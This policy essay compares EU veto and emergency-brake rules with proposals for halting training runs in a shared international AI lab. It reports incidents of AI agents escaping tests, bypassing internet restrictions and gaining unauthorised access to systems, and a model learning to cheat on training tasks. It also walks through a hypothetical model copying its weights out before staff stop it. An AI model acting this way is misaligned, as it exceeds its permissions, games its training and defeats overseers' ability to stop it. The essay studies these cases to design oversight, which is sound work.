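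Blake and Payton studied about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that smaller organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. A nine-member AI lab would probably count as both, so its members might reasonably expect strong individual protection. However, that protection could make the lab much less effective. In a survey of people working at international organisations, consensus rules were associated with lower ratings for solving problems.

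A brake protects member governments while hindering decisions less than unanimity does, because decisions pass by majority until somebody objects. The original Intelsat had a rule with a similar effect. Under its interim agreements, a substantive decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European backing. After 60 days the additional share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without European support, so European members acting together could delay a decision by two months but could not defeat it.

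A shared AI lab could use the same rule when members vote on starting a training run, since the delay would keep the run from starting. Once the run had started, the rule would have the opposite effect, because a proposal to stop would need extra support and training would continue while opponents of the run looked for votes. To protect a worried government at that point, the rule would have to let its objection alone stop the run, as an EU emergency brake stops the legislative procedure.

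Any such bargain also has to attract the United States. Forethought notes that the country could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international one. The International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, lacked weighted voting and failed to bring the United States in. No EU government could replace the Union, but the lab's largest member might be able to train frontier models on its own. The other eight founders can probably ask for a time-limited or conditional brake, but if they insisted on an unlimited one, they might lose the member they want to restrain.

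### The record of use

There is no official count of how often governments have invoked the Luxembourg compromise. In Hansard (1999), the British government told Parliament that neither it nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records, but that Britain had invoked the compromise twice, in July 1978 and May 1982. The other governments overrode the second attempt. In 1985 West Germany, which normally opposed the veto on principle, asked for discussion to continue until all agreed. Greece invoked the compromise at a meeting of farm ministers on 17 June 1988, according to another British answer in Hansard (1989).

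*Not dead yet* adds several later cases in which the compromise worked through alliances. A group of states including France, Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece had informally committed to support any of them that pleaded a vital interest. Together they usually had enough votes for a blocking minority, even if only one of them objected to the proposal itself. In 1999 Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights, and France and Britain backed Spain against one on air safety.

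The allies could also refuse to support a plea of vital interest. In 2014 David Cameron, Britain's prime minister, explored whether he could make one to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the Commission. President François Hollande of France replied that the choice would not determine a country's future, and the attempt failed.

An alliance of this kind would help the lab's smaller founders only where their votes could block something. Under Forethought's main proposal, an objector would need three allies to prevent deployment, but no alliance that excluded the United States could win a vote to stop a training run.

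The Ioannina mechanism was first used in October 1995, when farm ministers were about to approve a scheme that let governments compensate farmers for income lost through currency movements in neighbouring countries. Britain's minister, Douglas Hogg, invoked the mechanism because he wanted clearer rules on the payments. A second article in European Voice (1995) reports that the Commission then agreed to a change allowing it to end payments in the second or third year if exchange rates moved back in the farmers' favour. Sweden came round to the scheme and Britain abstained. Officials called the change mainly cosmetic, since the Commission would have prevented overcompensation anyway.

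The ministers adopted the scheme that week. The European Parliament's *National aid granted in compensation for losses of agricultural income* confirms that they discussed the Ioannina compromise before voting, and records that Italy voted against. But DW cites unnamed experts who knew of only one attempt to use the original mechanism, which failed and concerned Portuguese sardines. The 1995 reports are more reliable on the case they cover, but they do not rule out a second attempt to use the mechanism. *Not dead yet* describes the mechanism as having little practical relevance.

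No government appears to have used a treaty brake. Öberg's review covered only the criminal-law brakes and found no use of them by October 2021. There also seems to be no recorded use of the Article 48 brake.

### Why governments rarely use them

This record may be short because governments use a brake only when a vital interest is at stake, or because other governments make concessions early enough that nobody has to use it. The second explanation better fits the early history of the Luxembourg compromise. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986* describes a "veto culture", which researchers have linked to the stagnation of European politics in the 1970s. Britain's two declared uses are a poor measure of the veto's influence in this period, because ministers sought consensus on almost everything.

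Restraint seems the better explanation in criminal law. Belgium claimed that a proposed directive on access to a lawyer infringed central principles of its criminal justice system, where the preliminary investigation is partly inquisitorial. Öberg thinks this satisfied the conditions for using the brake. The other governments weakened the proposal but kept the right that Belgium objected to, and Belgium abstained. Poland made a similar complaint about a directive on legal aid and also abstained. In talks on the presumption of innocence, the threat of deadlock may have slightly weakened a clause on trials held in the defendant's absence. Öberg cautiously infers that pulling a brake alone does a government more political harm than vetoing a measure where the treaties require unanimity.

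Governments can also win concessions without a brake. France and Poland lacked the votes to block the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, but by September 2025 they were negotiating compensation, according to Ara's *Brussels wins the battle in France and ratifies the Mercosur agreement*. HuffPost Greece's *Η Γαλλία λέει «όχι» στην συμφωνία Mercosur* reports that President Emmanuel Macron later listed what France had obtained. The list included an extra €45 billion for payments to farmers across the EU from 2028 and a safeguard against surges in farm imports, which a single member state could ask to activate after a 5% change in prices and volumes. France and four other states still voted against the agreement in January 2026 and lost, according to La Nación's *Unión Europea-Mercosur*. Some of the influence that people credit to brakes may therefore come from the ordinary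 wish to avoid angering a minority.

In a shared AI lab, a brake would probably have most influence before a training run began, while members were still negotiating the plan. A government that could stop the run later might persuade the others to add a test or bring in an outside examiner. Once the run started, there would be much less to negotiate, and the brake would protect members only if a government was willing to use it. The Belgian case is discouraging on that point, because Belgium believed it had a valid ground and had a treaty right to act on it, but still held back. Such restraint keeps lawmaking moving, but in a lab it could let a dangerous run continue while a worried minister weighed the diplomatic consequences.

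### Brakes as leverage

A government that does not have to prove its reason for using a brake can use it to extract an unrelated concession. In September 2026, for example, France asked the EU to remove the billionaire Alisher Usmanov from its Russia sanctions list. Renewing the individual sanctions required the consent of all 27 governments, so one refusal could have endangered the whole list. Népszava's *Elkezdett ragadni az orbáni példa*, drawing on a Financial Times analysis, reports that several diplomats connected the request with talks to free French citizens in Azerbaijan. The EU removed Usmanov, and the next day Azerbaijan's president pardoned a Frenchman sentenced to ten years for espionage. France cited national security and did not confirm an exchange.

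Luxembourg then asked for the removal of Mikhail Fridman, who had a $16 billion arbitration claim against it over his frozen assets. The EU removed him too. It extended the sanctions on the roughly 3,000 others for three years, longer than usual, partly to avoid repeating the argument within months. A lab would face the same problem if it needed every member's periodic consent to continue a training run, because each renewal would give all nine governments a new chance to bargain.

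However, these were vetoes under a unanimity rule, which a government can use without declaring the kind of harm that an emergency brake requires. Defenders of brakes reply that the political damage from making a weak or unrelated claim deters most abuse. In 1995, several colleagues criticised Hogg for invoking Ioannina over a minor matter. Britain also gained little in 1996 from obstructing EU business over the ban on its beef exports. According to the account on European Sources Online, its partners promised only to examine requests for exports to countries outside the EU.

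Eleven EU governments now want to make it politically harder to block foreign policy decisions. Pala (2026), in *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction*, describes their request that no state link a decision to unrelated matters. The treaties let a state object to some majority-vote decisions for vital reasons of national policy, and the eleven want any state that does so to explain those reasons in detail. Petar Tanev, an expert on European politics, told The Insider's *Ряд стран ЕС потребовали отказаться от права вето* that the aim was to stop states from using vetoes as bargaining chips. He expects the political consequences of blocking to change before the voting procedure does.

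If governments use vetoes too freely, others may also find ways around those vetoes. After repeated trouble with national ratification, the Commission split the Mercosur package so that a qualified majority could approve the trade terms (Centre for European Reform, 2026). The United States could similarly respond to repeated halts by moving work from the shared lab to an American company. That prospect would discourage a small member from using its brake as a bargaining chip, but it would also discourage a member with a real safety concern from using the brake.

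With nine members instead of 27, fewer governments could obstruct, but each brake would give its holder more bargaining power. Delaying a social security law by a day costs almost nothing. If the $1 trillion that Forethought's proposal projects for the largest run bought equipment with a useful life of four years, each idle day would waste nearly $700 million, unless the lab found other work for the chips. A government could therefore ask for a great deal in return for ending a halt.

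Political retaliation would also work differently. EU governments meet constantly and vote on many subjects, so several of them can retaliate later against one that has been unreasonable. The lab would take far fewer decisions, and the most powerful critic of any halt would usually be the United States, on which the other founders rely for much of their security. Requiring a government to state a safety ground, and to win support from one or two other founders after the first few days, could limit the use of the brake as leverage without leaving Washington to decide the consequences of a halt. Britain's allies France and Ireland applied a similar test in 1982, when they refused to back its objection to a decision because its reason had nothing to do with the substance.

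## The case for letting technical staff stop training first

Engineers and safety researchers work directly with a model during training, so they will usually learn of a danger before any government does. A shared AI lab could let them stop a training run without consulting governments first. Governments would then decide how long it stays stopped.

The main argument for this order is that an unnecessary halt wastes some computing time, while a run that continues too long might do irreversible harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives examples of what a powerful enough model might do before its training ends, such as copying its weights to computers outside the developer's control, manipulating the people overseeing it, or speeding up AI research until people could no longer monitor it. New abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and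 a government could hardly prepare its position on an ability that nobody had predicted.

She also expects staff to disagree about how likely and how close a threat is, and expects the project's incentives to favour those who worry least. If a halt needed approval at every level of management, a worried engineer would have to persuade each manager while training continued. Letting the engineer stop the run first means that those who want to continue have to make their case while it is stopped.

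A rule that lets technical staff stop training first depends on good monitoring, because staff do not always see the danger first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Hugging Face ended the intrusion before it knew who was behind it, and that four more days passed before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. OpenAI's staff could have shut the agents down at any time, but that power was useless until they knew what the agents were doing.

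### From the first alarm to the board

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her protocol for a project run by the US government alone. She assumes the government has taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Because only one government is in charge, she did not need rules for sharing authority among several.

1. A member of the technical staff suspects an extreme and imminent risk. The model may be pursuing harmful goals, trying to break out of its training environment or crossing a danger threshold that the project set in advance. Any staff member, however junior, may call an immediate halt.
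2. One designated contact carries out the instruction. Senior staff take turns in this post and have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. Within the hour, the person who called the halt sends a report justifying it to two internal teams. One checks that the project follows its safety rules, and the other estimates the risk.
4. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a designated senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
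5. A longer halt needs more senior approval. Unless staff resolve the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt.

She offers the times as an example rather than a fixed rule. The designated contact is meant to save time, because stopping a run is technically simple but getting the right permissions could delay it. The contact does not seem to have discretion to refuse. With only one contact, a halt could fail if that person were ill or asleep, so a lab would also need a deputy on duty.

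An order to stop can also come from the project's leaders, who may be the first to learn of some dangers, such as a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. The President, acting alone, could then order an immediate halt. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch, so the President's order would go through the same contact. A shared lab with isolated data centres in several countries would need such a person at each site. Forethought's kill switches would work there only if somebody on the premises obeyed the leader who used them.

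Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board that decides whether training resumes to consist of civilian technical experts, with binding powers granted by Congress. Her main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. Her proposed board would judge only technical safety and leave strategic questions, such as whether to negotiate with rivals during a halt, to other parts of the government.

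A shared lab could copy this arrangement and let its member governments appoint the experts. It could instead put the governments' own representatives on the board, but then the effect of a staff decision to stop training would depend on the board's voting rules. Under Forethought's rules, for example, the United States could restart the run with its own votes as soon as the board met.

### Decision gates

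Emergency halts deal with surprises. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes decision gates at predictable points in a model's development:

- before pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training;
- after pre-training and before post-training, which refines the model's behaviour and skills;
- before the project uses the model internally, for example to speed up its own research;
- before the model receives access to more systems, data or computing power.

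At each gate, the technical teams must present a safety case, and the board must approve it by a supermajority. If the teams cannot make the case, the project stops, even if they fail only because nobody yet knows how to demonstrate safety.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a similar standard for reactors, whose designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set comparable limits for AI, but she accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She wants the project to apply the standard strictly anyway, so she concludes that it will probably have to pause. A government that joined a shared lab to build AGI quickly might therefore reject her gates.

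The supermajority also lets a minority of the board keep a run stopped. She does not specify the board's size or the share of votes required. If the board had five members and a two-thirds threshold, approval would take four votes, so any two members could hold the model at a gate. She also suggests requiring a supermajority to resume training after a pause, because that decision may be irreversible.

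This leaves a gap in the protocol. Suppose three of the five members want to resume after an emergency halt and two want to extend it. Neither group has enough votes, because resuming requires a supermajority and extending requires a majority. The run would presumably stay stopped, since the teams must present a safety case before it can resume, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not say so. Such omissions are common. Perez surveyed forty laws and other AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping, none of which fully explained when a system could start again.

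If a deadlock does keep the run stopped, her protocol works much like the EU's Article 48 brake. In both, one objection suspends the process, which ends unless enough people agree to revive it. The main difference is that a junior engineer can object under her protocol, while only a government can under Article 48.

### The precedents

Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop production while staff deal with a suspected threat to quality or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse says this kind of broad authority is common and effective in high-stakes workplaces. But a fault on a car assembly line is usually easier to recognise than a dangerous ability in a half-trained model, so an AI lab should expect more false alarms.

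Her second precedent is stop-work authority, which allows employees to raise concerns and refuse dangerous work without fear of retaliation. It is common in construction and manufacturing safety programmes. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court protected a similar right for workers who reasonably fear serious injury or death. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such rulings protect a person who refuses a task but don't give anyone the right to stop an entire project. They therefore support shielding staff from retaliation more than they support the halt itself.

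Even people with clear authority to stop something may not do so. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. For an engineer at an AI lab, the hazard would be less visible, and stopping would be much more expensive and could damage the engineer's career. Airlines had a related problem and, after several fatal accidents in the 1970s, began training junior crew members to speak up. A lab would probably need similar training and regular drills.

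People can also stop a system without good cause. California's oil refineries limit this risk by dividing the authority. According to Perez, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator gives the order.

The CRITIC system, which US intelligence agencies created for urgent warnings, is a precedent for the reports that follow a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. According to Tidwell's declassified article, *Notes on the Critic System*, the system started on 21 July 1958, and the times are averages for messages from a reporter in the field to intelligence users in Washington, not the White House. The average fell to about an hour and a half in the first few months, and to "an hour or less" by the end of the first year.

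Besides the new procedures, Tidwell credits better communications equipment and better handling of messages within the agencies. Senders caused some of the delays. One wrote a message of 3,000 code groups for equipment that sent 60 or 100 words a minute. Another addressed a warning to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so officials had to wake him in the middle of the night to authorise its release before the intended recipients could see it. A lab could avoid such delays by setting a short format for the one-hour report and fixing its recipients in advance.

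CRITIC also let reporters abroad decide whether information was urgent, but officials in Washington evaluated it before passing it to the White House. The agencies accepted that many warnings would prove unimportant, because a reporter could not see whether an event was part of a larger pattern. Engineers at separate data centres would have the same difficulty. However, an unnecessary CRITIC message did little harm, while an unnecessary halt would leave thousands of chips idle. CRITIC is therefore stronger evidence for rapid reporting than for letting anyone stop a run.

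### Sabotage by insiders

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use a false safety concern to sabotage the project. One alternative is to let staff only request a pause, which internal safety teams would have to review promptly. Whether that would be fast enough depends on how quickly a model could escape control. Some researchers think an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly rebutted it. The most cautious policy is therefore to let every staff member stop the run immediately. She accepts some risk of sabotage and expects to reduce it by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour.

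Her reply is fairly convincing for a single national project. By the earlier estimate, an idle hour in a $1 trillion run would waste nearly $29 million, which is a large sum but a small fraction of the run's cost. The government could also vet its staff and prosecute a saboteur.

In a shared lab, an engineer might be acting for a government that wants a delay, either to let its own AI programme catch up or to win a concession on another subject. The nine founders Forethought proposes are all American partners, so the danger would be lower than in a lab that included both the United States and China. But even friendly governments have used vetoes for leverage, and a government could disown a halt by an engineer more easily than one by a minister.

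The one-hour limit would do little to prevent repeated halts. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how often a person may call one, so several engineers could take turns stopping the run, each claiming to have seen something new. If someone's last alarm had proved baseless, the lab could require a colleague, ideally of another nationality, to co-sign their next one. It would also have to accept honest mistakes, because staff who feared punishment for a false alarm might not report a real danger.

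Rivalry could also keep a genuine warning from being believed or even raised. American managers might dismiss a Chinese engineer's alarm as a delaying tactic, and a government might press its own citizens not to interrupt a run that it wanted to finish. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff who dispute safety decisions through a separate channel have a representative speak for them, so that they can remain anonymous. A shared lab could use the same method for the one-hour report, with only the designated contact knowing who had called the halt. The contact's nationality would also matter, and rotating the post among the members would at least prevent one government from controlling it permanently.

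A smaller group with the power to stop training would be easier to vet. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent team inside each company's lab, with the same access as employees, its own funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. The proposal draws on bank supervision, where a bank cannot punish its supervisor by withholding pay. In a shared lab, officials on loan from a member government would be independent of the lab but not of that government. A common fund that no single member could cut off would protect them from both. But the team might hear of a danger later than the engineers working on the run.

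### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, has also proposed letting technical officials act first. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty, which the United States and China would lead, is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until it is safe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under international supervision, but it would not set up a joint lab.

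Two bodies would run the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would monitor training and propose technical rules. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council could make its own decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries in the treaty would have no veto unless they gained a seat on the Council.

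The draft contains two ways to act quickly. Under one, if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the computing thresholds, the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval.

The technical body may also order a pause if its monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in a particular run. The pause has no fixed time limit and lasts until the technical body considers it safe to proceed. The Council does not have to approve the order, but the general veto appears to apply, so either member could end the pause. The draft sets no minimum period before a veto, so a pause might last only minutes.

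It is less clear whether a member could also use the general veto against an emergency rule change during the first 30 days. The clause on emergency changes mentions the Council's approval and vetoes only after that period, which suggests that no member can veto the change before then. But the general veto has no exception for emergency changes. A final text would have to settle whether it applies, because that determines whether the Director-General can guarantee a month's halt.

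### How a veto can restart a run

A veto over a halt has the opposite effect to an EU emergency brake. A government that uses the Article 48 brake stops a new law while existing law continues to apply. But if a member of MIRI's Executive Council vetoes a pause, the pause ends and training continues, so the veto blocks the safety measure.

Suppose a Chinese developer is carrying out a permitted run, and the technical body pauses it after seeing a dangerous ability. The United States wants to extend the pause, but China vetoes the extension. The draft doesn't bar a member from voting on its own developer's run, so training could resume over American objections. An EU-style brake would let the United States keep the run stopped.

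Each country that joins the EU adds another government that can stop a law under Article 48, whereas each new member of MIRI's Council would add another government that could end a halt. If a shared lab gave each of its nine founders this kind of veto, any one of them could end a technical halt.

Before training begins, however, the draft treaty works more like the EU brake. A run in the supervised range needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The treaty does not require them to give grounds, refer the dispute to national leaders or decide within four months, so their power is stronger than an EU government's. This power could also discourage reckless vetoes later, because a country that ended a justified pause would need the other's approval for its next run.

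The table compares these rules with the Article 48 brake and with Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol.

| Mechanism | Who acts first | What one government can do | What happens without further agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 48 brake** | One member state | Suspend the draft law | The draft falls after four months |
| **Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency halt** | Any member of the technical staff | The US President can also order a halt; there are no other governments | Not stated; the run probably stays stopped |
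| **Scher and colleagues: approval before a run** | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country can prevent the run | The run does not start |
| **Scher and colleagues: pause during a run** | The technical body | Either country can apparently end the pause | The pause continues until the technical body lifts it |
| **Scher and colleagues: emergency rule change** | The Director-General | Either country can refuse to extend it | The change lapses after 30 days |

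Scher and colleagues give the two countries so much control because they doubt that any agreement could work without both, and because they worry that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions. The veto also matters less under their treaty than it would in a shared lab, because the treaty already bans the largest and most dangerous runs. A shared lab would train the world's most capable models, so letting a single government end a halt would be much riskier.

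The lab could keep MIRI's fast technical decision but change how a halt ends. If lifting a halt required a supermajority, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for resuming training, one impatient government could not restart the run alone. But several governments acting together could keep it stopped indefinitely, including for reasons unrelated to safety. Making the halt lapse after 30 days would prevent that, but a government that wanted to continue training could then wait for the deadline.

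## Whether a halt can wait: hours against months

Governments can argue about a draft EU law for months without changing anyone's rights, because existing law applies until they adopt a new one. A rule that works for EU legislation could fail if a shared AI lab copied it exactly, because the computers would go on training the model while the governments argued, unless the objection itself stopped them.

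### What an objection has to stop

Suspensive effect protects the status quo. In the EU, the status quo is existing law, but once a training run is under way, the status quo is training and a halt is the proposed change.

Suppose a lab has copied Article 48 word for word and most of its members want to stop a training run. A government that wants the run to continue could suspend the proposal to halt by declaring that a halt would damage its important interests. Training would continue for four months, and the proposal would then fail unless the leaders had revived it by consensus. A government alarmed by the run could not use the brake to stop it, because an EU brake works only against a draft and the members approved the run before it started.

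If an objection to the run stopped the computers directly, and no government could suspend the halt, the length of the time limit would mainly affect the cost. If the computers stand idle for the full four months, or about 2,900 hours, the model learns nothing more and takes no further actions, so a long limit does not make it more dangerous. But at the earlier estimate of nearly $700 million a day, the lab would waste about $84 billion unless it found other work for the chips, and rivals might catch up. Those are good reasons to choose a shorter limit.

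Even a very short time limit on discussion gives little protection without suspensive effect. If a lab copied the Ioannina mechanism but cut its "reasonable time" for discussion to a single day, the model would still train throughout that day, because the discussion would only delay a vote, and a run in progress does not need another vote to continue.

### One incident, hour by hour

In a hypothetical incident, a shared lab is training a model whose weights take up two terabytes. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, during a stage of training in which the model writes and runs programs, it begins copying its weights to a computer outside the lab. The connection carries 500 megabits a second, so the copy will take almost nine hours. A monitor raises an alert after 15 minutes, and the engineer on duty spends another half hour ruling out a false alarm.

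If staff may halt training on their own authority, she calls a halt at 2:45. The contact on duty ends the run and closes the connection after about 8% of the weights have been transferred out. Her report is due an hour later, and the lab's board considers the case that morning.

If governments alone may order a halt, she has to alert them instead. If one of them reacts quickly, an official takes her call at 3:30, and a minister gets a briefing at 7:00 and objects at 8:00, six hours after the copying began.

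- **Emergency brake.** If the lab has adapted the brake so that an objection stops the computers, the run ends at 8:00. Two-thirds of the weights have left, probably too few for anyone to run the model. The four-month period then begins with the computers idle. If the minister had been on a plane until noon, the brake would have come too late.
- **Luxembourg compromise.** The minister pleads very important interests. The other governments agree to keep talking and hold back from voting, but training continues and the copy is complete just before 11:00. They could vote to stop the run, but a government that wanted to continue could plead important interests of its own, and the others would then hold back from that vote too.
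- **Ioannina mechanism.** One government is usually not enough. Four of Forethought's nine founders can block a major decision, and 55% of four is 2.2, so three founders could demand a discussion. If the minister finds two allies by 2 p.m., the discussion opens about three hours after the copy was complete.

| Time since copying began | Staff halt | Brake that stops the run | Luxembourg compromise | Ioannina mechanism |
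|---|---|---|---|---|
| **45 minutes** | Run stops; 8% copied | Run continues | Run continues | Run continues |
| **6 hours** | Board reviews the halt | Run stops; two-thirds copied | One government objects; run continues | One government objects, too few to use the mechanism |
| **9 hours** | Run idle | Run idle | Copy complete | Copy complete |
| **12 hours** | Run idle unless the board has restarted it | Run idle | Talks continue | Three governments open a discussion |
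| **4 months** | Depends on the board | Run ends for good unless the leaders have revived it | Talks may still continue | Discussion has probably ended |

The result depends heavily on connection speed. At 10 gigabits a second, the same copy would take 27 minutes and finish while the engineer was still checking the alert, so only an automatic stop would be fast enough. A danger that built up over several weeks, such as an improvement in the model's knowledge of biology, would leave time for ministers to meet, but they would still need a rule that stopped the run if they could not agree.

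### How quickly companies stopped in 2026

AI companies halted training or testing several times in 2026. The relevant durations in each case are how long the company took to notice the problem, how long it then took to stop, and how long the halt lasted.

#### OpenAI, July and August

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much time can pass before a lab knows there is something to stop. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and extended their access the next day. On 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests that day. It linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

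It took eight days to detect the attack, and the decision to stop came on the day of the alert. But in late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant the agents' actions were, and the company resumed its cyber tests after repairs. Staff within a single company had the warning for about seven weeks, and in that time the people in charge did not stop the tests for good. A shared lab would have to pass such a warning between staff of several nationalities, and perhaps on to several governments.

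OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a board that could meet and decide within 24 hours might have been fast enough. The estimate comes from tests on an incident whose course OpenAI already knew, so it may overstate how well the system would have performed.

The halts that followed lasted much longer than it took to decide on them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September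 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

When OpenAI's monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like suspensive effect, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but the activity goes on during the 30 minutes.

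#### OpenAI, September

On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

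If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took five times the allowed time. A similar delay in the hypothetical incident would have let the model copy nearly a third of its weights. No minister or board caused the delay, so giving engineers the power to stop training is not enough. They also need to know who must use that power when the automatic system fails.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it could confirm that the gap was closed and run further security tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That matches a count from 20 September, when staff stopped the affected run, so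 the wider pause may have been shorter. OpenAI decided never to resume training the affected model.

#### Anthropic, February to August

Anthropic took much longer to discover some of its incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office, citing Anthropic's own account, dates the earliest incident to April and says it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

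Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the halts that followed. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some tasks were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software.

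Anthropic had noticed an earlier problem sooner. In February it saw signs that a model was learning to cheat on its training tasks, and it restored a version saved three days earlier, before the model had learned to cheat. In three days, a short time for a government, a model can pick up a habit that its developers then have to remove.

#### Anthropic, November

In the year's longest announced delay, Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security around its weights. UA.News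 (2026), in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

| Case | Time to notice | Time to stop | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July and August** | 8 days from the start of the attack | Began stopping tests on the day of the alert | Two weeks for some training; the largest run on hold until 28 August |
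| **OpenAI, September** | 15 minutes | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| **Anthropic, April to August** | About three months for the earliest incident | Anthropic gives no dates | Several weeks for riskier training tasks; longer for some |
| **Anthropic, November** | No incident | Decided before training began | At least six weeks |

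A board of governments could have handled the November decision at an ordinary meeting. It could also have reviewed the August and September halts while they were in force, since those lasted 11 days to several weeks. But it could hardly have made the initial September decision to stop, when two and a half hours was already too slow.

Article 48's four months would be too long for such a review. That is about eleven times the length of OpenAI's September pause, so the company could have fixed the fault, tested the repair and resumed training long before the leaders had to decide. A first review after a week or two would fit these cases better.

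The companies also lifted their halts in parts. After the July incident, OpenAI examined each type of work separately and let some resume under new controls while other work stayed paused. An EU brake cannot be lifted in parts, because the whole draft either goes back to the ministers or stays blocked. Members of a shared lab would need a way to approve some activities while keeping others stopped. Otherwise, they might have to choose between restarting too much and halting for too long.

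### What the company cases leave open

These cases are weak evidence of how quickly several governments would act together. In each one, a single company owned the model, employed the people who stopped it and decided when to resume. Nobody had to explain a technical finding to nine governments, find a minister with the right security clearance or wait for a cabinet to agree.

Governments mostly learned of the decisions from the companies. When OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, its most capable model at the time, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No other owner had a formal right to oppose the delay or demand a longer one, so the case doesn't show what happens when a model's owners disagree.

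OpenAI and Anthropic paid for their own pauses, but if a small member of a shared lab called a halt, the other members would pay most of the cost. That might make the small member quicker to call a halt and the largest investor quicker to object.

Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, and they cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. The cases still give a rough lower limit on how long a board would take to order a halt, because a board would presumably need longer than a company whose staff all answer to the same managers. That supports leaving the first stop to staff or to an automatic system, but it does not show how long governments would need afterwards.

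### Agreeing on the wait in advance

Governments can act more slowly if they agree beforehand that a model will stay unused for a set period. Amodei wants US law to require a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. According to UA.News, a government agency could extend the period, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei also describes a period of 14 days after training each model, during which Anthropic would not use it for research that expands AI capabilities.

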